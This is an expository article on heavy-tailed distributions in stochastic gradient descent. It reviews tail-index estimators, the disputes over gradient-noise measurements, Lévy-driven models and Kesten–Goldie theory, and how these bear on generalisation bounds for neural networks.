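# Heavy tails and the generalisation of stochastic gradient descent: the bounds, their assumptions and finite data

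## What heavy tails and generalisation bounds are

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. It adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, computing each one from a random handful of training examples instead of all of them. Because the steps are random, the final parameters are random too. In some settings their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that values far from the centre are much more common than under a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Since 2020 the machine-learning researcher Umut Şimşekli and a changing group of co-authors have proved theorems that connect the heaviness of such tails with how well a trained model does on examples it has never seen. Such theorems are called generalisation bounds.

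### Fresh data and reused data

Write $w$ for the list of the model's $d$ parameters, $z$ for a data point, and $f(w,z)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on that point. One step of SGD is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k}\nabla f(w_k, z_i).$$

Here $\Omega_k$ is the batch for step $k$, $b$ is the number of points in it, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards lower loss.

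The formula doesn't specify where the batch comes from, and much of what follows depends on this. Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare two cases. Online (single-pass) SGD takes its batches in order from an endless supply of data and never reuses a point. Offline (multi-pass) SGD draws every batch from a fixed dataset of $n$ points. With 50,000 points and batches of 100, an offline run of 50,000 steps uses each point about a hundred times.

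In the online case, the loss on each new batch also fairly measures how well the model generalises, since the model has not yet trained on that batch. Offline, the model trains repeatedly on the same $n$ points and can fit their peculiarities, so its loss on them may be lower than its loss on new data.

### What a bound on the gap guarantees

Let $\ell(w,z)$ be the loss used to judge the model, which may differ from the loss $f$ used in training. A classifier, for instance, is usually trained on a smooth loss but judged by its share of wrong answers. The population loss is the average over the whole data distribution, $L(w)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(w,z)]$. The training loss is the average over the dataset $S$, $\hat L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i)$. The generalisation gap is $L(w)-\hat L_S(w)$. Nobody can compute $L$ exactly, because the data distribution is unknown. Test data give an estimate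 of $L$, while a generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the gap without any test data.

The simplest case is a model that somebody fixed before drawing the dataset. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that

$$|L(w)-\hat L_S(w)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\gamma.$$

For $n=50{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.006. The probability is over the draw of the dataset, so if many people each collected their own 50,000 points, the inequality would fail for at most 5% of them. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) attributes these failures to an "unusual" training set. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) proved the first of the heavy-tail bounds. Because SGD is also random, the $1-\gamma$ in that bound covers both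 the dataset and the algorithm's random choices. Some later bounds are weaker because they control only the average gap.

The simple calculation no longer applies after training, because the parameters then depend on the data. The standard fix, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through, is to require the inequality to hold for every candidate model at once. With $M$ candidates, $\log(2/\gamma)$ becomes $\log(2M/\gamma)$. Even if each parameter is a single bit, a network with a million parameters has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. At $n=50{,}000$ the bound is then about 2.6, which is vacuous (true but useless) because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. Researchers therefore look for a measure of complexity that depends on where SGD goes in parameter space instead of on the number of parameters. The heaviness of the tails is one possible measure.

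Even a tight bound on the gap must be added to the training loss to give a bound on test error. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an untrained network. If it guesses among ten equally common classes, it is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training set and new data, so its gap is close to zero. This matters particularly for heavy tails, because very noisy training could keep the gap small by stopping the model from fitting anything.

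### Power laws and the tail index

A random variable $X$ has a power-law tail with tail index $\alpha>0$ when

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} t^{\alpha}\,\mathbb{P}(|X|>t)=c$$

for some constant $c>0$. For large $t$, then, the probability of exceeding $t$ is roughly $c\,t^{-\alpha}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. For a vector, such as the parameters of a network, the same definition applies to its length.

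The tail index $\alpha$ determines which moments are finite. The moment $\mathbb{E}|X|^p$ equals $\int_0^\infty p\,t^{p-1}\,\mathbb{P}(|X|>t)\,dt$. For large $t$, the integrand behaves like $t^{p-1-\alpha}$, so the integral is finite exactly when $p<\alpha$.

| Tail index $\alpha$ | Fall in probability when a high threshold grows tenfold | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X\rvert$ | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X\rvert^2$ | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X\rvert^3$ |
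|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | finite | finite | infinite |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | finite | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 10 times | infinite | infinite | infinite |

So the mean and variance are both finite at $\alpha=3$, only the mean is finite at $\alpha=1.5$, and neither is finite at $\alpha=1$. For comparison, a Gaussian variable has about a 5% probability of falling more than 2 standard deviations from its mean, and a probability below $10^{-88}$ of falling more than 20 standard deviations from it.

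Experimenters cannot observe infinite variance directly, because any finite sample has a finite variance. If the true variance is infinite, the sample variance keeps growing in sudden jumps as more data are added. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) uses a broader definition, under which a tail is heavy if it decays more slowly than any exponential. This includes the log-normal distribution, whose moments are all finite. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) notes that log-normals, and power laws with an exponential cut-off, can be indistinguishable from true power laws in data.

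Papers use $\alpha$ for two different exponents. If the tail probability falls like $t^{-\alpha}$, the density falls like $t^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Researchers who fit eigenvalue spectra usually quote the exponent of the density and call that $\alpha$ too, so a value of 3 in their work corresponds to a tail index of 2.

### Stable noise and the continuous-time model

Add up many independent copies of a variable with finite variance, rescale, and the central limit theorem delivers a Gaussian. If the copies have power-law tails with an index below 2, a generalised version of the theorem delivers an α-stable distribution instead. The symmetric members of this family have the characteristic function

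$$\mathbb{E}\,[e^{i\omega X}]=e^{-|\sigma\omega|^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha\le 2,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. At $\alpha=2$ this is a Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the Cauchy distribution. Everywhere below 2 the distribution has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$. The family stops at 2, however. A variable with tail index 3 is heavy-tailed, but its sums converge to a Gaussian, and α-stable noise cannot represent it.

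Averaging reduces stable noise less when the tails are heavier. The mean of $b$ independent copies has $b^{1/\alpha-1}$ times the scale of one copy. For a batch of 100, that factor is 0.1 in the Gaussian case and about 0.22 at $\alpha=1.5$. At $\alpha=1$ it is 1, so averaging over the batch doesn't reduce the noise at all.

A Lévy process is the continuous-time counterpart of a running sum of independent noise. It starts at zero, its changes over non-overlapping time intervals are independent, and the distribution of a change depends only on the interval's length. A technical condition also rules out jumps at times fixed in advance. In the α-stable Lévy process $L_t^\alpha$, a change over time $t$ is α-stable with scale $t^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=2$ the process is $\sqrt2$ times Brownian motion, which has continuous paths, but when $\alpha<2$ the paths have jumps.

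Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this process as a model for SGD. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $f$ over the dataset, and let $U_k$ be the gradient noise, meaning the batch gradient minus the full gradient $\nabla\hat F$. The SGD step becomes $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\nabla \hat F(w_k)-\eta U_k$. They assumed that every coordinate of $U_k$ is α-stable with scale $\sigma$. Count each step as a time $\eta$, so that one unit of time holds $1/\eta$ steps. The noise that accumulates over that unit has scale $\eta\sigma\cdot(1/\eta)^{1/\alpha}=\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\sigma$, which gives the Lévy-driven stochastic differential equation (SDE)

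$$dW_t=-\nabla \hat F(W_t)\,dt+\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,\sigma\,dL_t^{\alpha}.$$

The first term is downhill motion, and the second adds random jumps. Setting $\alpha=2$ gives the older Brownian model of SGD. *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation* (Dupuis and Şimşekli, 2024) covers only $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, because the process has no mean when $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

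The stable noise in this equation is a modelling assumption. In offline SGD, for a fixed $w$ and a dataset of $n$ points, there are only finitely many possible batches, so $U_k$ takes finitely many values and has finite variance. Its distribution therefore cannot follow an exact power law.

### Four things that go by the name "heavy-tailed"

Evidence about tails comes from quite different measurements, and authors have often passed from one to another without much comment.

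Gradient noise is the randomness of a single step. One measures it by holding $w$ fixed, drawing many batches and recording how the gradient varies between them. It is easy to measure, by mistake, how the entries of one gradient vary across parameters. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of variation on LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, using untrained weights, CIFAR-10 photographs and batches of 100. Across parameters, a power law passed the test in 81.8% of iterations. Across batches, it passed for none of the parameters, while a Gaussian passed for 66.8% of them. They think earlier reports of heavy-tailed gradient noise actually described the variation across parameters.

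The parameters have a separate distribution over repeated runs, which one could sample by training many times with new random batches and recording the final parameters of each run. If SGD runs long enough with a constant step size, this distribution can settle into a stationary one. The theorems on the origin of heavy tails describe this stationary distribution, which can be heavy-tailed even when the gradient noise is not. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that online SGD on a linear regression with Gaussian data can have a stationary distribution with infinite variance, although the gradient noise in that problem has finite moments of every order at any fixed $w$.

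Relating the distribution of weights across repeated runs to the histogram of weights inside one trained network takes an extra assumption. In *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) assume that, as the network becomes infinitely wide and training infinitely long, the weights in a layer become independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution. Under that assumption, the weights in one large layer can replace samples from many runs. The paper leaves the proof that SGD has this property to future work.

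The eigenvalue spectrum is a property of a whole weight matrix $W$, plotted as a histogram of the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$. Independent entries with sufficiently heavy tails produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, but so can strong correlations between entries that are not heavy-tailed. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, already warned against inferring heavy-tailed entries from the spectrum. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues nevertheless took such spectra as a sign that the weights are heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues cite measurements showing that modern trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries.

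### From tails to generalisation

The research programme depends on the following argument. SGD with a large step or a small batch produces heavy tails, so a heavy-tailed SDE is a fair model of SGD. The SDE satisfies a generalisation bound that depends on $\alpha$. The tails therefore help to explain why networks trained with SGD generalise.

The theorems that derive heavy tails from SGD itself assume online SGD. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues observe that the generalisation bounds rely on exact heavy tails, which to their knowledge can occur only with infinite data. But the bounds are meant to explain the generalisation gap, which arises from training on finite datasets.

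Replacing SGD with the SDE is probably the weakest step. The SDE approximates SGD when the step size is small, but the heavy tails appear when it is large. The SDE also assumes heavy-tailed noise, whereas in the regression example the tails build up over many steps with light-tailed noise. A Lévy process has independent increments, but Tan and colleagues found that the gradient noise was clearly correlated over time in both ResNet-56, an image classifier, and the small language model NanoGPT. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still lists a predictive theory of SGD with realistic noise among the field's open problems.

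The bounds are proved for the SDE under their stated assumptions. Because they are upper bounds, a bound that decreases as the tails get heavier does not show that the generalisation gap also decreases. Showing that requires experiments, and experimenters mostly vary $\alpha$ by changing the step size or the batch size, which also changes much else about training.

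## Measuring tails in trained neural networks

Two sets of measurements from 2018 and 2019 started the research on heavy tails in SGD. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban estimated the tail index of gradient noise, and Martin and Mahoney examined the eigenvalue spectra of weight matrices. Researchers have disputed the gradient-noise result ever since, and much of the dispute is about the statistical estimator used to obtain it.

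### The first measurements

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and up to 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They also trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used SGD without momentum or weight decay, usually with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 500. Every 100 steps, they split the training set into disjoint batches and computed the gradient noise for each one.

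On CIFAR-10 the estimated tail index $\alpha$ was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks of every size. For AlexNet it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform well. On MNIST, larger networks gave lower values. Taken literally, $\alpha=1.1$ means that averaging over a batch of 100 examples reduces the noise by only about a third. The batch size barely affected the estimates. In a nine-layer network $\alpha$ fell quickly during roughly the first thousand steps, and accuracy dropped suddenly when $\alpha$ reached its minimum, then recovered. The three researchers took this as a sign of the jumps that a Lévy process makes.

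The original paper showed a heavy-tailed histogram of noise sizes, but it pooled the noise from the whole training run. Pooling Gaussian noise of different variances is enough to make a histogram look heavy-tailed. An extended version, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019), corrected this by redrawing the histogram for single iterations. The noise then looked roughly Gaussian at the first iteration and heavy-tailed at the last. Pooling is also a problem for the estimates of $\alpha$.

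Martin and Mahoney, by contrast, measured the spectrum of the trained weights. They compared it with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for a large matrix $W$ with independent Gaussian entries and places them between two sharp edges. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, they retrained LeNet5, a small network from 1998, on MNIST. In one 2,450 × 500 layer, the law fitted the bulk of the 500 eigenvalues, up to about 3.5, and a few outliers reached as far as 25. For a 4,096 × 1,000 layer of AlexNet, they found no good Marchenko–Pastur fit and used a power law instead.

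They then trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectra of the network's fully connected layers went from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. The longer version of the paper, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), compares this with self-organised criticality, a theory from physics about systems that develop power laws without outside tuning.

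These spectra are poor evidence for infinite variance, even if one ignores correlations between the weights. In Martin and Mahoney's model, independent entries with tail index $\mu$ between 2 and 4 give an eigenvalue density that falls like $\lambda^{-(1+\mu/2)}$. A fitted exponent of 2.5 then corresponds to $\mu=3$, for which the weights have finite variance.

### How the usual estimator works

The 2019 estimates of $\alpha$ come from a formula that the statisticians Mohammadi, Mohammadpour and Ogata published in 2015. It uses the defining property of symmetric stable variables: the sum of $K_1$ independent copies of $X$ has the same distribution as $K_1^{1/\alpha}X$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

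$$\mathbb{E}\log|X_1+\dots+X_{K_1}|-\mathbb{E}\log|X|=\frac1\alpha\log K_1 .$$

To apply this, one takes $K=K_1K_2$ numbers, cuts the list into $K_2$ blocks of length $K_1$, and adds up each block to get $Y_1,\dots,Y_{K_2}$. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\frac1\alpha}=\frac{1}{\log K_1}\left(\frac1{K_2}\sum_{i=1}^{K_2}\log|Y_i|-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|X_i|\right).$$

Şimşekli and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated stable data, using 1,000 blocks of 100 values, and it accurately recovered $\alpha$ over a wide range. They preferred it to older tools such as Hill's estimator, which can fail on stable data.

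The formula measures how fast sums grow. It never looks at the tail itself, so it returns an index for any data whatsoever. For independent data with mean zero and a finite standard deviation $s$, the central limit theorem gives, for large blocks,

$$\widehat{\frac1\alpha}\approx\frac12+\frac{\log s-0.635-\mathbb{E}\log|X|}{\log K_1}.$$

The second term is zero for Gaussian data, because then $\mathbb{E}\log|X|=\log s-0.635$. For other data it can be positive or negative, and it shrinks only as fast as $1/\log K_1$. The table gives three examples in which every moment is finite.

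| Data | Block length $K_1$ | Estimated $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform between −1 and 1 | 100 | about 2.2 |
| Independent Gaussians whose standard deviations vary (their logarithms are normal with standard deviation 1) | 1,000 | about 1.55 |
| Gaussians that are identical within each block | any | 1 |

The index of a stable distribution cannot exceed 2. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues got some estimates above 2 in their 2020 paper on the Hausdorff dimension, and called them an artefact of the estimator. Estimates below 2 can be artefacts too, but they are harder to spot because heavy-tailed stable distributions do have indices in that range.

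The last two rows are close to what happened in 2019. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 500 yield only 100 noise vectors, each with one value per parameter. To get a bigger sample, Şimşekli and colleagues joined the coordinates of all the vectors into one long list. The estimator sums blocks of this list, and in a large network a typical block contains the noise of many parameters for a single batch. This noise differs in size between parameters and is correlated. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, so for any one training example, the gradients for all the weights leading from a ReLU layer into one neuron have the same sign or are zero. Strong positive correlation pulls the estimate towards 1. The estimator could therefore have returned the values between 1.0 and 1.2 without any heavy tails, though this doesn't prove that correlation produced them.

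The estimate's insensitivity to batch size is also inconclusive. Averaging over more examples shrinks every parameter's noise by the same factor without changing the correlations or relative sizes, so the pooled estimate would stay the same. Exactly stable noise would also keep the same tail index.

In the extended paper, Şimşekli and colleagues also checked whether the data were stable. If they are, sums of two or three independent copies have the same index as a single copy. They estimated the index from single values and from sums, and accepted a difference of up to 0.05. Fully connected networks on MNIST passed, but some on CIFAR-10 failed. The failures were narrow for the network as a whole but large for some hidden layers in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The check can miss errors in the original estimate because it uses the same pooled lists and the same estimator. For example,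 Gaussians that are identical within each block would pass with an estimated index of 1.

Later papers that measure the distribution of the parameters, beginning with one by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, average many SGD iterates before applying the estimator. The estimator requires a stable distribution, and a single iterate can have a power-law tail without being stable. If the tail index is below 2, the generalised central limit theorem makes the centred average of many iterates approximately stable. But after averaging, any true index above 2, whether 2.5 or 10, gives an estimate close to 2.

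### Testing gradient noise across batches

Within months of the first paper, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues objected in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2019) that the estimator assumes stable data and independent coordinates, so they tested the noise without it. At regular points in training they froze the network, drew 1,000 independent batches and projected each noise vector onto 1,000 random directions. For each direction they applied two standard tests of whether the 1,000 projected values could be Gaussian. On simulated stable data, the tests correctly rejected a Gaussian for $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 1.8.

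For ResNet18, the noise passed tests for Gaussianity throughout training with batches of 4,096 and failed them throughout with batches of 32. With batches of 256, it passed early in training and failed later. Other architectures behaved similarly. These results are hard to reconcile with the stable model, because averaging stable noise does not change its index, so noise that is stable and non-Gaussian at a batch size of 32 would still be non-Gaussian at 4,096.

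However, a random projection is a weighted sum over all the parameters, and summing tends to hide non-Gaussian behaviour in individual parameters if their variance is finite. The experiment is therefore better evidence against infinite variance than for Gaussian noise in each parameter.

Xie and colleagues tested the noise in individual parameters of a LeNet. No parameter's noise passed as a power law before training or after training on CIFAR-10, so the result was not peculiar to random weights. After training, a Gaussian passed for 56.6% of the parameters. When they tested across the parameters of a single gradient instead, a power law passed in 69.2% of iterations. They traced this to the covariance matrix of the gradients, whose eigenvalues roughly follow a power law. The noise is therefore much larger in some directions than in others, as in the second row of the table above. Xie and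 colleagues also wrote that Panigrahi's group had not tested true minibatch noise, but this seems to be a mistake, since the group used 1,000 independent batches.

Their results don't show that the noise is Gaussian, either. At the 5% significance level they used, Gaussian noise should pass about 95% of the time, but the pass rate stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. With small batches, the pass rate for the Gaussian test fell, but the rate for the power-law test stayed near zero. So for many parameters, neither distribution fits the noise. Rejecting a power law also isn't quite the same as rejecting an α-stable distribution, which follows a power law only far from its centre.

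Slow convergence to a Gaussian would explain much of this. For noise that averages $b$ independent terms with standard deviation $s$, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the distance from a Gaussian by a constant times

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X|^3}{s^3\sqrt b}.$$

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) relates the share of parameters with Gaussian noise in each layer to this third moment. In ResNet the share was generally above 85%, and in both ResNet and AlexNet it rose with the batch size. On this account, the noise has finite variance, but small batches average too few examples for the central limit theorem to make it approximately Gaussian.

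The best case for stable noise comes from Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They accepted the criticism of pooling and measured the noise of each parameter separately across batches in trained networks. They used three ResNets on CINIC-10, an image dataset, with batches of 400, and the language model BERT-base on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. For 150 random parameters in each network, they fitted a Gaussian, a stable distribution with one $\alpha$ shared by all parameters, and a stable distribution with a separate $\alpha$ for each parameter. The table gives the average squared error of each fit. The errors are comparable only within a row.

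| Network | Gaussian | Stable, one shared $\alpha$ | Stable, separate $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| BERT-base, batch of 8 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| BERT-base, batch of 32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A separate $\alpha$ gives the lowest squared error every time, by a factor of three for BERT with small batches. The comparison slightly favours it, because stable distributions include the Gaussian and have one more parameter to adjust. Squared error also gives little weight to the far tail, where the probabilities are tiny, so a low error may mostly reflect a good fit near the centre. A shared $\alpha$, which the SDE of the 2019 paper uses, fits the ResNets worse than a Gaussian does.

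Battash and Lindenbaum and Xie and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Battash and Lindenbaum asked which of three distributions fits the noise best, while Xie and colleagues asked whether a given distribution fits well enough to be the true one. Noise with a sharper peak than a Gaussian and a longer tail, but not a power-law one, would give both results. That seems the most likely explanation, at least for ordinary image classifiers. The BERT result is much weaker evidence about language models, since it covers 150 parameters of one model on one small task.

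### Which settings control the tail of the parameters

The parameters can be heavy-tailed even when the gradient noise is not, so their tail has to be studied separately. A common rule of thumb is that the ratio $\eta/b$ of step size to batch size controls the randomness of SGD. If the ratio also determined the tail index, experimenters could change it through either setting and see the same effect on the index.

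Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, found that it does not. They studied linear regression with a single parameter and an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs with variance $a$. The tail index of the stationary distribution is approximately

$$\alpha\approx\frac{2b}{a\eta}-b,$$

and their simulations agreed with the formula. The continuous-time approximation gives $2b/(a\eta)+1$ instead, which depends only on $\eta/b$. The two differ by $b+1$, so the continuous-time model always predicts tails that are too light.

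With $a=1$ and $\eta/b$ fixed at 0.5, the tail index is 3 for a batch of 1 with step size 0.5, 2 for a batch of 2 with step size 1, and 1 for a batch of 3 with step size 1.5. The same ratio can therefore give a finite variance, the borderline case where the variance becomes infinite, or an infinite mean. This result is for a one-parameter regression, but there is no obvious reason for neural networks to be simpler. A plot of $\alpha$ or test error against $\eta/b$ may therefore mix runs with quite different tails.

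### What a finite sample can tell apart

*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi, 2026) describes the tail law of gradient noise as still under debate. It assumes noise whose tails can be heavier than a Gaussian's but are lighter than any power law. The tail probabilities are at most of order $\exp(-c(\log t)^{\beta})$ with $\beta>1$, which allows log-normal noise. One motivation is that other researchers had found nearly log-normal sizes for the gradients backpropagated through a network, which are a different quantity from gradient noise.

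A log-normal distribution is easily mistaken for a power law. Suppose that $\log X$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 2. Hill's estimator takes the values above a threshold, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold, and inverts the average. From 1,000 samples, the largest 5% would give an index of about 1.2 with a standard error of about 0.17. Every moment of $X$ is finite, but this estimate looks like clear evidence of infinite variance. As the threshold increases, the estimate keeps rising, to about 1.8 for the largest 0.1% of values and about 2.6 for the largest one in a million, whereas for a true power law it would level off. Checking this takes millions of samples for each parameter, and the experiments above used between a hundred and a few thousand batches.

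Tong and colleagues note that the noise at fixed parameters is bounded when the dataset is finite. A power law can therefore hold only over a limited range of noise sizes, and a tail index describes the slope within that range.

In *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026) assume power-law-type tails in their infinite-variance theory, but write that it is often infeasible in practice to verify whether data have them. They construct confidence regions for the parameters so that the leading effect of $\alpha$ cancels and they do not have to estimate it. The heavy-tail generalisation bounds cannot avoid $\alpha$ in this way, because it appears in the bounds themselves.

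## Least squares with an endless supply of data

For linear regression with fresh data at every step, one can calculate the tail index of SGD instead of estimating it. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues did this for Gaussian inputs, and their result is the standard account of how SGD can turn light-tailed data into heavy-tailed parameters.

### Noise that grows with distance

Start with a single parameter $w$. Each data point is an input $a$ and a target $y$, the model predicts $aw$, and the loss is $\frac12(aw-y)^2$. The gradient is $a(aw-y)$, so one step of SGD is

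$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta A)\,w+\eta B,\qquad A=\frac1b\sum_i a_i^2,\quad B=\frac1b\sum_i a_iy_i.$$

Let $w^*$ be the best parameter, and suppose that $y=aw^*+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $a$ and has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

$$w-w^*\leftarrow(1-\eta A)(w-w^*)+\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i.$$

The random factor $1-\eta A$ is called multiplicative noise. It multiplies the current distance from $w^*$, so the randomness of a step grows with that distance. The last term is additive noise, whose size doesn't depend on $w$. The Lévy-driven SDE has only additive noise.

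With standard Gaussian inputs, a batch size of one and $\eta=1/2$, the factor is $1-a^2/2$. Its average is 1/2, so the average step halves the distance to $w^*$. But in about 4.6% of steps, $|a|>2$ and the factor's absolute value exceeds 1. An input of 3 gives a factor of −3.5, so SGD overshoots and lands 3.5 times as far away on the other side. Two such inputs in a row multiply the distance by about 12.

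Runs of this kind produce a power law. Suppose a step multiplies the distance by $g>1$ with probability $p$. Then $k$ such steps in a row have probability $p^k$ and multiply the distance by $t=g^k$. This probability equals $t^{-\log(1/p)/\log g}$. No single step has to multiply the distance by a large factor, so the power law can arise even when the inputs are light-tailed.

### The Kesten–Goldie theorem

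The exact exponent comes from a theorem much older than deep learning. Kesten (1973), in *Random difference equations and renewal theory for products of random matrices*, proved it for matrices. Goldie (1991), in *Implicit Renewal Theory and Tails of Solutions of Random Equations*, gave a simpler proof in one dimension that also covers other random equations. Write $M=1-\eta A$ and $Q=\eta B$, with independent draws of the pair $(M,Q)$ at each step. The theorem has four conditions:

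1. $\mathbb{E}\log|M|<0$.
2. Some $\alpha>0$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}|M|^\alpha=1$, and both $\mathbb{E}|Q|^\alpha$ and $\mathbb{E}\big[|M|^\alpha\max(\log|M|,0)\big]$ are finite.
3. The values of $\log|M|$ do not all lie on a lattice $\{0,\pm h,\pm2h,\dots\}$.
4. No single value of $w$ satisfies $Mw+Q=w$ at every step.

Then SGD has a unique stationary distribution, and a variable $w_\infty$ with that distribution satisfies

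$$\lim_{t\to\infty}t^\alpha\,\mathbb{P}(|w_\infty|>t)=c>0.$$

Condition 1 makes a stationary distribution possible. The logarithm of a product of factors is the sum of their logarithms. If these are negative on average, the sum drifts downwards, so the starting point gradually stops affecting SGD's iterates.

Condition 2 depends on the function $h(s)=\mathbb{E}|M|^s$, which is convex and equals 1 at $s=0$, where its slope, $\mathbb{E}\log|M|$, is negative. It can return to 1 only if $|M|$ sometimes exceeds 1. *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* (2025) explains that if $h$ never returns to 1, the stationary distribution has an exponentially light tail under some further technical assumptions. Inputs that never exceed $R$ in size therefore give no power law when $\eta\le2/R^2$. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so they give a power law at every step size that satisfies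 condition 1, although $\alpha$ goes to infinity as $\eta$ goes to zero.

A short calculation shows why the root of $h(\alpha)=1$ is the tail index. Far from the origin, $Q$ hardly matters, so $|w_\infty|$ and $|M||w_\infty|$ must have nearly the same tail. If $\mathbb{P}(|w_\infty|>t)\approx ct^{-\alpha}$, then the tail after one more step is

$$\mathbb{P}(|M||w_\infty|>t)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(t/|M|)^{-\alpha}\big]=c\,t^{-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|M|^\alpha.$$

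The two agree only if $\mathbb{E}|M|^\alpha=1$.

The proof makes this rigorous by changing the probabilities. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (Kevei, 2015) describes the central idea, which is to multiply each outcome's probability by $|M|^\alpha$. Condition 2 ensures that the new probabilities add up to 1. Under them, $\log|M|$ has a positive average, so the rare outward runs become typical. A renewal theorem, which describes how often a random walk with upward drift visits distant intervals, then gives the limit $c$.

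The renewal step uses condition 3. Kevei (2016) shows in *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* that when $\log M$ lies on a lattice, the tail is $t^{-\alpha}$ times a function that may keep oscillating as $\log t$ grows. Continuous inputs rule out the lattice case. Kevei's version of the theorem also assumes $M\ge0$, but $M$ is negative when an SGD step overshoots. *Stochastic recurrence equation with diagonal matrices* (2021) restates Goldie's result for factors of either sign.

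### One parameter with Gaussian inputs

With standard Gaussian inputs and $b=1$, the factor is $M=1-\eta a^2$. The moments $\mathbb{E}a^2=1$, $\mathbb{E}a^4=3$, $\mathbb{E}a^6=15$ and $\mathbb{E}a^8=105$ give

$$\mathbb{E}M^2=1-2\eta+3\eta^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}M^4=1-4\eta+18\eta^2-60\eta^3+105\eta^4.$$

The first expression equals 1 at $\eta=2/3$, so the tail index there is 2, and the stationary variance is infinite at that step size and above. The second equals 1 at about $\eta=0.383$, where the fourth moment becomes infinite. The table adds two more step sizes, and its third column gives the typical factor, $\exp(\mathbb{E}\log|M|)$.

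| Step size $\eta$ | Steps that increase the distance ($\lvert M\rvert>1$) | Typical factor | Tail index $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.383 | 2.2% | 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.62 | 2.9 |
| 0.667 | 8.3% | 0.61 | 2 |
| 1.05 | 17% | 0.67 | 1 |

The typical factor barely changes over this range, while $\alpha$ falls from 4 to 1. The tail index therefore depends on the rare expanding steps and is a poor measure of how fast an ordinary run approaches $w^*$. Condition 1 fails at about $\eta=2.42$, and beyond that SGD has no stationary distribution.

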